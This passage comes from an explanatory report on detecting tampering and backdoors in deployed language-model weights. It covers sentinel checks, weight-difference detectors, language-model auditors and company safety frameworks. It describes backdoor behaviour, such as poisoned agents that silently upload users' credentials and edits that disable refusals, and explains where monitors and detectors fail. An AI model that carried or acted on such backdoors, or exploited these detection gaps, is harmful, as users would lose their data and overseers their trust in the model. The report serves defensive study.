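3. The user adjusts the prompt's attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence one another, so that the sentinels don't affect the real answer.
4. The server processes everything under a method that keeps the prompt's contents secret from it, and returns logits for every position.
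5. The user compares the sentinels' logits with the stored ones.

In tests on a small Llama model, this comparison covered about 385,000 logits. Honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 4.08 in total. One step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471, and converting the weights to 8-bit produced one of at least 3,499. For Qwen, honest runs differed by up to 10.91, and one step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 1,090. Pal and colleagues recommend an alarm threshold between 15 and 20.

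The gap is large enough that a change much smaller than one fine-tuning step might be detectable, but the experiments did not include an edit to a few neurons. They also compared logits at 32-bit precision. Companies usually serve large models at lower precision, where rounding would probably narrow the gap.

The protection depends on keeping the sentinels' positions secret. With a 100-token prompt, the chance of guessing all three positions is about 1 in 177,000. But a server that processed all but one random position correctly would still pass about 97% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that any single token of the real request was processed correctly.

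Three sentinels add only about 3% to the work of processing a 100-token prompt. Keeping them secret adds much more, because general methods for computing on hidden data are very slow. Secure enclaves are faster, and a company that already uses them for its models could add sentinels with little extra overhead.

### Why test prompts rarely contain the trigger

The methods above detect a backdoor through its side effects. Testers can see the backdoor act only if a prompt contains the trigger, and random prompts almost never do. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as Llama 3 does, there are about 2 × 10^15 possible sequences. A million random prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about a billion three-token sequences, so the chance that the trigger is among them is about 1 in 2 million.

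A tester can improve these odds by guessing the kind of trigger. Zeng and colleagues describe a backdoor triggered by a particular date, and a tester who suspected this could try every date in the next ten years with about 3,650 prompts. But the tester would have to think of trying dates, write them in the right format and put them where they would trigger the backdoor. An invented name or an unusual combination of ordinary words would be much harder to guess.

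A canary that detects a side effect gives little help in identifying the cause. Chauvin and colleagues point out that log-probability tracking can't distinguish a changed model from changed infrastructure, or identify what changed. The company has to check whether a software update, a different chip or a new system prompt caused the alarm, and then compare the weights with the reference. An edit made during a scheduled update is especially easy to miss, because engineers expect the model's responses to the canaries to change afterwards.

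### A proof that testing can fail

Testing can fail even when the tester has unlimited patience and an excellent choice of prompts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can forge one in a realistic amount of time without the secret key.
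- The tester has realistic computing power and can't simply try every possible input.
- The tester can send inputs to the original model and the backdoored one and see their outputs, but can't look inside either.

Under these assumptions, any classifier has a backdoored version that testers have only a negligible chance of distinguishing from the original. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. Someone with the key can activate the backdoor by slightly changing almost any input.

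The theorem rules out any general testing method guaranteed to find every backdoor. Better prompts and exact probabilities don't help, because the two models give identical outputs on every input the tester could realistically find. The assumption about signatures is mild, since much of internet security already depends on it.

The theorem doesn't mean every backdoor is undetectable. The seven-neuron edit shifts the model's ordinary predictions slightly, which a sensitive canary could detect. The construction in the proof adds a complete signature checker to the model, and the theorem doesn't show that one could fit into a few edited neurons.

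Comparing the weights with a stored reference avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Two models that behave identically in every test still have different hashes if even one weight differs. The company needs a trustworthy copy or hash from before the edit, but it doesn't need to know the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some simpler kinds of model, even a person who can read all the weights can't tell whether a backdoor is present. That result assumes the person has only the suspect model, so it doesn't apply when there is a clean copy to compare it with.

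Rechecking real traffic is another way to avoid the theorem's limit. The tester in the proof has to find an input that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who uses the backdoor sends such an input to the company's servers, where the company can recheck it.

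## Can tampering be found by examining the weights?

Someone who knows how legitimate training changes a model's weights can sometimes recognize tampering by examining them. In published experiments, this has worked best when the examiner had an earlier version of the model for comparison. Without one, the best detectors still found most of the edits they were tested on, but they also flagged enough clean models that most of their alarms would be false in routine use.

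A company that holds a trusted reference copy of the exact weights can compare the deployed weights with it directly, so it doesn't need to examine them for signs of tampering. Examination matters when the reference is missing, or when an insider made the edit before anyone signed the reference. It also matters after an approved round of fine-tuning, when a hash mismatch is expected.

### Comparing two versions

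Subtracting an earlier version's weights from the suspect's leaves only the change:

change = suspect weights − earlier weights

Legitimate fine-tuning spreads changes across most of the model, while an edit to a few neurons greatly changes a few weight vectors. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every model with the version it supposedly derives from.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, put a number on this with a set of tools called Neural Sentinel. The tools measure how far each row of a weight matrix has moved and compare it with the other rows:

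z = (change in this row − average change) ÷ standard deviation

One method flags any row with a z-score above 3. In one test, Tanveer edited about 0.0002% of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, so that a trigger made it write a short marker. The edit barely affected the model's behavior on eight ordinary prompts. Its most likely next token never changed, and the KL divergence averaged 0.000015. But the largest z-score in the weights was 226, far above the threshold.

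That was an easy case, because the edit was the only difference between the two versions. A high z-score also doesn't mean that a backdoor works. Each model's largest z-score ranged from 28 to 226 across six edited models, but three failed to produce the planted output when Tanveer checked.

Honest fine-tuning can set off the same alarm. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with a common original:

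| Change to the model | Matrices changed | Largest z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that planted a backdoor | 3 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning that planted a backdoor | 196 | 14.6 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 |

The rule flagged all three versions. The number of changed matrices distinguishes the direct edit from the other two, but it would not if an insider added the edit to an approved round of fine-tuning. None of the three versions combined a direct edit with fine-tuning.

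### Does poisoned training move a model further?

An insider who controls the training data can plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, without editing any weights by hand. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did this to two Qwen3 software agents, with 4 and 8 billion weights. Once the system date reached 2026, the poisoned agents ran an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning it in their replies. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

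Pallakonda and colleagues also trained a benign version of each model with the same recipe and the same data, minus the poisoned half. They then measured how far each version had drifted from the original, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each group of weights, this is the largest gap between the old and new distributions of values:

D = largest value, over all x, of |share of old weights below x − share of new weights below x|

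They summarized each model by its highest D.

| Model | Benign fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models drifted further than the benign ones even after the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the gap. No single threshold would work for both models, because the benign 8B model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4B one. To interpret a drift score, an auditor needs a benign model trained with the same recipe as the suspect model, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test what happens when the recipes differ. A company should know its own recipes better than an outsider would, but the insider may be the person who recorded them.

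Measuring drift this way would also miss an edit to a few neurons, because changing a share p of the values in a matrix can raise D by at most p. The seven neurons that Zeng and colleagues edited in Nemotron-Terminal-8B make up less than 0.06% of each matrix they belong to, so D would stay below 0.0006. Legitimate fine-tuning of the 4B model produced five times that much drift. A company therefore has to check individual rows to find a small edit, as well as overall drift to find poisoned training.

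Two other checks caught the same backdoor without comparing weights. When Pallakonda and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 2.0, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on 2–4% of ordinary requests, while the benign models never did in 12,000 trials. A monitor that read each command before it ran caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. Both results concern one planted command, and the temperature test searched for text the researchers already knew.

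### Reading the behavior out of the change

A z-score or a drift score gives no clue about what an update does. To find out, researchers split the change in each matrix into its main directions, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

change = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which the altered matrix now shifts the model's internal state, the matching v is the input pattern that triggers the shift, and σ is the shift's strength. The terms with the largest σ often correspond to what the model has newly learned.

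Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor live requests. They recorded how strongly ordinary requests lined up with each direction, then flagged any request outside the usual range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, this caught 93–100% of triggered requests the first time they appeared and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of benign ones. Because the method checks individual requests, it finds a backdoor only when someone uses it. A company could still use the alarms to choose which answers to inspect. For a backdoor that fires only once, this should work better than inspecting a random sample.

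Investigators can also translate the directions into words by calculating which tokens each one makes more likely. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version mentions whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, so a good method should rank "whale" near the top of its list of tokens. The best weight-based method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

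Petrowitsch and colleagues say this score is for comparing methods, not detecting tampering, because someone has to know the right word in advance. An auditor would see only lists of words and have to notice that "whale" doesn't belong. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two apparent detections were false. In one, a method that seemed to have found the trigger ranked it just as high in a model without a backdoor, because the phrase was in the training data.

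Comparing the two models' outputs worked as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors, but much worse on backdoors trained to show no sign of themselves without the trigger. That disguise mostly didn't affect the best weight-based method. Other disguises affected the weight-based method more than the output comparison, and no method held up against all of them.

Finding the trigger itself is harder than finding the behavior, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, managed it on small models. Khilar calculated how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own, this was nearly useless, since the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score reflected the original model. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes:

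standard score = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with about 360 million weights each. Differences in training settings initially caused false alarms on two of six clean models, but rescaling the changes removed both. The method failed completely against two kinds of attacker that Khilar built with knowledge of how it worked.

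Khilar also restored the original value of every weight the method had read, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so those weights were not what made it work. A company that finds a trigger this way should restore an earlier version of the whole model, because repairing only the suspicious weights may leave the backdoor in place.

### Asking a language model to review an update

Mendoza-Smith's altered repair combined a useful fix with a backdoor, which shows why a reviewer needs to know what an update was supposed to do. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this kind of review on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that Bulut had trained to write code. The main backdoor made the model's code send web requests to a different address when the prompt contained a trigger.

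A fixed script compared the weights before and after each update and wrote a one-page summary of the tokens most affected. GPT-6 Astra read the summary, six example tasks, and a brief stating what the update should change. In one case, every web address in the examples ended in "test", and the summary listed "invalid" as the token that gained most where the model was about to write that ending. None of 22 clean updates had this effect, and GPT-6 Astra concluded that this update was redirecting requests.

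GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). It flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when Bulut removed the revealing rows, and one when the brief permitted the redirect.

The method did much worse outside the case it was designed for:

| Test | Backdoored updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Main redirect | 40 of 47 |
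| Redirect to an address that resembles a real one | 11 of 16 |
| Extra web request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Backdoors proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Main redirect, planted with LoRA | 0 of 48 |

Detection also fell when poisoned examples made up less of the training data, from 15 of 16 updates at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. A smaller language model given the same pages flagged none of the 47 updates.

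Much of GPT-6 Astra's success came from the summary. A simple script that read the same summary also caught 40 of the 47, although it flagged 26 clean updates, compared with seven for GPT-6 Astra. In Bulut's main comparison, which averaged results over several groups of reviews, the script was right 88.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 92.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut ran the original and updated models on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the update made more likely. Given that list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 planted with LoRA. A company reviewing its own update can easily run the models as well as read their weights. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about either check. A repeat test on a model with a billion weights found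 all nine backdoors and raised no false alarms on 27 clean updates, but it was too small to support firm conclusions.

Auditors with more access can also miss harmful changes. Bulut cites an earlier auditing agent that could read the fine-tuning data and query both versions of the model. At a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 56.2% of its audits of harmful fine-tunes.

### Inspecting a model on its own

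In an earlier pilot by Bulut, backdoors were much easier to detect when models were compared. A language model given a backdoored and a clean fine-tune of the same small model picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones. It often detected the changed output but didn't classify it as a backdoor without finding the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan had similar trouble when they applied their method to a single model's weights instead of the difference between two models' weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

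Zeng and colleagues ran the largest test on bigger models. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three models with 8 to 31 billion weights. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every checkpoint in a separate session of up to two hours. Both could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no clean copy and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

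| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

An accusation from either auditor is strong evidence of tampering. Astra, for example, accused 83 edited checkpoints and only one clean one. Clearing a checkpoint is much weaker evidence that it is clean. Astra never cleared one, and Opus 5.5 cleared 47 that had been edited. Opus was only about 2.3 times as likely to clear a clean checkpoint as an edited one, so if the estimated chance of tampering was 10% beforehand, it would still be nearly 5% after Opus cleared the model.

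Zeng and colleagues also built a cheaper detector that runs without a language model. It combines five measurements of the neurons, such as how large a neuron's weights are compared with its neighbors' and how strongly its output favors a single token. They based two of the measurements on how language models had spotted the edits and three on the mathematics of the edits. They fitted the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, where it flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

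With so few checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. More seriously, Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on the family of edits it was built from. The 91.4% result is evidence that a company could catch someone who used this published technique, but not that it could catch someone who used a different one.

Tanveer's Neural Sentinel includes a scanner that can work without a clean copy. It feeds rare and special tokens to the model and looks for suspicious commands in the output, such as a request to open a program. In Tanveer's wider study, which tried to plant backdoors in 18 checkpoints, the weights were the object of attack, but the scanner's strongest verdict comes from what a model writes. Tanveer tested it on a separate set of 22 models:

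| Models | Called backdoored | Called suspicious | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner never wrongly reported tampering, but it also didn't clear any model, so a company would have to investigate every model it scanned. Tanveer had also refined the rules on these same models, so the four detections probably overstate how well the scanner would work on new ones.

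### How many alarms would be real?

Tampering is presumably rare, and a detector for rare events can produce mostly false alarms even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with, and the detector of Zeng and colleagues performs as well as it did in their test. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really is tampered with is

P = (0.001 × 0.914) ÷ (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.9%

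In 100,000 checkpoints, 100 of them bad, the detector would find 91 of the bad ones but also flag about 9,700 good ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

The outcome is very different if the company already has reason to suspect tampering, such as a canary whose answer changed or an unexplained log entry. The last column of this table assumes that such evidence has raised the chance of tampering to 10%.

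| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Real alarms if 1 in 1,000 is tampered with | Real alarms if 1 in 10 is tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of Zeng and colleagues | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra, inspecting one model | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, inspecting one model | 56.1% | 1.9% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reading Bulut's summary | 85.1% | 2.2% | 4% | 81% |

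The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because Bulut tested different backdoors and models from Zeng and colleagues. The auditors' figures are also based on only one false alarm for one auditor and two for the other, so the true figures could easily be several times better or worse.

If one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with, Zeng and colleagues' detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be real. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take around 3,300 clean checkpoints with no false alarms, but Zeng and colleagues tested 31.

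False alarms are a much bigger problem for a site that hosts models than for an AI company. If a detector wrongly flags a tenth of the models it checks, a site that receives thousands of uploads a week could not investigate every alarm. A company that approves 50 updates a year would get about five false alarms, and could have someone trace each one. It could also run the detector on the previous version of the model. If that version triggers the same alarm for the same neurons, the latest update probably didn't cause it, though an older edit still might have.

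### Larger models and edits built to hide

Most of these methods have worked on models far smaller than the ones companies serve. Khilar quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research program on detecting backdoors, that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect, the score for one group of detectors that examine LoRA adapters fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. Zeng and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging because they included models with up to 31 billion weights, though that is still far smaller than Kimi K3.

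Running a suspect model can help detect hidden behavior, but has been less effective at finding what triggers it. According to Khilar, the best published scanner of this type found 36 of 41 sleeper agents, models with hidden triggered behavior, without a false alarm. In a public competition to recover the triggers, methods that searched for inputs found about 16% of them, roughly the same as a simple baseline of random sentences.

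There are also theoretical limits to what anyone can find in a single set of weights. Besides the result of Goldwasser and colleagues for simple models, Khilar cites proofs that undetectable backdoors can exist in image models and in one class of networks where even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not find them.

Khilar, citing work by Kaneko, argues that these proofs don't rule out detecting backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The undetectable constructions depend on a trigger check that is extremely hard to learn from examples, and training on poisoned data can only install what the model can learn. This argument is reassuring about someone who tampers with the training data, but it doesn't cover an insider with write access, who can set the weights directly without training the model.

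## What do company safety frameworks and laws require?

The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta don't require anyone to check that the served weights match the evaluated ones. Meta promises to protect its weights from tampering by insiders. Anthropic addresses that threat mainly in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow unilaterally. California law requires large developers to describe how they prevent unauthorized changes to weights, but in most cases they have to report such a change only after it has led to an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

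A safety framework sets out which dangers a company tests its models for, what safeguards it applies and who decides whether to release a model. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes them as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Gaps in the frameworks can therefore reappear in the laws.

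Company safety frameworks contain both commitments, which are things a company says it will do, and goals, which it aims for but may miss or revise. Much of what companies have published about insiders and tampering consists of goals or recommendations.

### RAND's five levels

Anthropic measures its security partly against *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report on preventing theft. RAND defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

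| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organizations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations in their top-priority operations |

The levels partly apply to tampering, because they describe attackers and keeping an attacker out also prevents edits. But two companies at the same level could differ greatly in how well they resist edits. A cap on outgoing data hinders theft but not edits made in place. Comparing the served weights with a trusted hash every hour would do almost nothing against theft, so a company could plausibly reach a high level without doing it.

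General security standards address integrity more clearly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls called SP 800-53. One of them, SI-7, calls for organizations to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to their software, firmware and information. Each organization decides which software and information to cover, so an AI company could include its served weights. NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI specifically recommends that developers protect model weights from unauthorized modification as well as unauthorized access.

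Private companies don't have to follow either document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, cites SP 800-53 as a standard that OpenAI's security practices align with, and Anthropic's 2025 policy cites it too. Both cite the whole catalog, so the citations don't show whether either company applies SI-7 to its weights.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on May 14, 2025. It defines ASL-3, a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For security, ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy counted Anthropic's own employees among these attackers, but a footnote excluded the employees best placed to do harm.

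The footnote defines "basic insider risk" as risk from someone who has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights, and "sophisticated insider risk" as risk from someone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk, but put sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state outside the scope of ASL-3. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

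Under these definitions, anyone who can edit the weights directly is a sophisticated insider, whatever their skills, because they have access to a system that processes the weights. They are therefore outside the scope of ASL-3. To edit the weights, the employees still in scope would have to break into such a system or find a colleague to help.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves many people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

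This argument is reasonable for theft, but it doesn't cover edits. If an insider used one of the small edits described earlier to stop a deployed model from refusing harmful requests, the edit would weaken the model's safeguards for every user at once, which is close to what Anthropic feared from a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also runs separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, so the edit alone wouldn't remove all protection.

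Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 eight days after the change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened a requirement just before it had to meet it.

In Anthropic's defense, the exclusion limited what the company promised but not necessarily what it did. Its published controls on access to weights, such as approval by a second person, applied to the employees the footnote excluded. Anthropic also put the exclusion in writing, which other companies often don't do. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that OpenAI had not said which attackers it did and didn't plan to withstand, and cited Anthropic's policy as the inspiration for its request for this information.

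### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if only the careful companies slowed down, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once an AI system can help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons. This security would be meant to stop such teams from causing a catastrophe by stealing or modifying a model.

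The strongest language about insiders applies at a higher threshold, when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or is dramatically speeding up AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for "the possibility of unauthorized modification of models". Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO".

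The scope is much broader than in 2025, but Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations. In a few cases, they come closer to a commitment. For example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model above the higher threshold, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations and delay development as needed. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach the level of automated research as soon as early 2027.

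The security section of Anthropic's roadmap covers "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. Anthropic wants to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, but it has not published the full list. In October 2026 it added physical security to this work because it is building more of its own data centers. Its prototype for checking that outputs came from specific weights also began as a roadmap goal.

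Anthropic says its goals are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade its progress in public. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from May 15 to September 30. In October it retired a goal on keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, which had included reviewing a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training. Anthropic stopped doing this review routinely because it found nothing that existing checks had missed. Stopping was a sensible way to save effort, but sampling was already unlikely to find a small amount of deliberate tampering.

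Anthropic's most relevant firm commitment is to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the security measures that protect the models it covers, and Anthropic must then keep to those measures or track and report noteworthy changes. The policy doesn't require regular comparisons of served and reference weights, but if a risk report listed them as a measure in place, the same rule would apply to them.

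Anthropic's reports are too infrequent to give timely warning of a tampered model. Each one describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If someone altered a model just after that date, the next report could be about seven months away, and it could mention the change only if Anthropic had found it.

Anthropic also commits to an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. It must get a separate outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model above the automated research threshold and Anthropic has withheld a lot of important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Risk report reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and comment on its reasoning, but the policy doesn't provide for them to inspect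 the serving machines.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report. This creates a conflict of interest if the report has to assess the risk from the chief executive. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so one of them could notice if it is misleading. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one board member, but the policy doesn't require this for complaints about the chief executive.

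### OpenAI's controls on changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets security practices for models with "High" capability, meaning they could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The practices are meant to protect against "external and internal adversaries". OpenAI limits each person's access to what their job requires, separates duties and logs access. It also requires a formal process to authorize, document, test and approve changes to systems, applications and infrastructure. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the company should be able to reverse them.

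OpenAI's practices are useful against insider edits, but the list of things they cover doesn't mention weights. A team could treat the weights on a serving machine as infrastructure, so that two people would have to approve any change, or as data, so that only the access rules would apply. It is also unclear how binding the practices are, because OpenAI writes that it "will require" them but puts them in an appendix that it describes as illustrative.

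OpenAI wants outside auditors to validate its security regularly. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews each major deployment, but the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions. As at Anthropic, the main protection against a dishonest chief executive is therefore the board, which can act only after it learns of the problem.

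Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on August 18, 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. The decision followed the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 18, 2026, emphasizes sandboxes, alignment tests, blocking safeguards and monitoring, all aimed mainly at misbehaving models and misuse by customers.

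OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the requirements of California law and the EU's code of practice. In it, OpenAI promises to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical assets, including weights. The company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logs. It also screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity to guard against insiders.

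Integrity is a stated aim of OpenAI's framework, but most of the specific measures control who can access the weights. None of them would reveal that an approved employee had changed the weights while doing approved work. OpenAI tests its security through internal and outside assessments, including simulated attacks. An assessor could make a harmless edit to a deployed model to test whether it is detected, but the framework doesn't call for this.

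### Meta's promise on tampering

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, has the plainest statement about insider tampering. Meta says it maintains controls to protect the weights of the most advanced models it releases from "exfiltration or tampering by internal and external threat actors". The statement covers edits as well as exfiltration (copying the weights out), and it doesn't exempt employees with high-level access.

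Meta strengthens these protections for more dangerous models. For a "high" risk model, it promises tighter access controls and security to prevent tampering or exfiltration. For a "critical" risk model, it promises to prevent them "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which means cost may limit the protection. Meta doesn't add this qualification for less dangerous models.

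One possible explanation is that, as Meta writes elsewhere in the framework, very strict limits on access to weights are incompatible with active development, because a larger team has to work with the model. Under the first version of the framework, from February 2025, Meta would have stopped developing a critical model. It now continues if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, so more people may keep access to the models that most need protection.

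Meta relies mostly on internal checks. An internal governance team periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance. Meta also publishes a report with each major release, with an overview of how it secures the weights. Employees can report violations anonymously, but every report eventually reaches the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who run the process. An employee who suspected either of them of a violation might hesitate to report it.

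Other companies' frameworks from 2025 concentrated on theft. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version tied its security recommendations to the risk of exfiltration and used RAND's security levels. In August 2025, xAI wrote that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Microsoft's February 2025 framework did list insiders and most cybercrime groups as attackers that high-risk models need protection from. All three documents predate the California law.

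### The frameworks compared

The table separates Anthropic's policy from its roadmap and OpenAI's own framework from its legal one, because they carry different weight.

| Document | Does it name unauthorized changes to models? | Which insiders are in scope? | Does it require a check that served weights match evaluated ones? | Who verifies compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes, in recommendations for the industry | Everyone up to the chief executive, at the highest threshold | No | Outside reviewers, for procedures and some risk reports |
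| Anthropic, roadmap (October 2026) | Yes, as sabotage or manipulation | Human and AI insiders | No, though a prototype exists | Anthropic grades itself in public |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025, being rewritten) | Only changes to systems and infrastructure | "Internal adversaries", without detail | No | Outside security auditors, with board oversight |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Indirectly, through "integrity" | Employees and contractors | No | Internal and outside security assessments |
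| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Yes, as tampering | "Internal" attackers, without detail | No | Internal governance team and board |

The outside reviewers in the last column mostly examine documents, procedures or general security. An auditor could confirm that a company controls and logs access to its weights and trains its staff, without knowing whether the model the company served on a given day was the one it had tested.

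In their frameworks, the companies also assume that ordinary changes to a model are harmless unless they make it more capable. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a version it has fine-tuned or converted to lower precision if the original was below the High threshold. Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications has the same risk level as the original. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

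This makes sense for the risks the companies had in mind, since testing every conversion in full would take enormous effort. But a backdoor can change whom a model serves without changing its abilities in areas such as chemistry or hacking. A rule that requires new tests only when capability rises would miss such a change, and the tests themselves might miss it too. Requiring a second team to reproduce each conversion and compare hashes would be a safeguard that takes less work than repeating the whole evaluation.

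### California's law and "unreleased" weights

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

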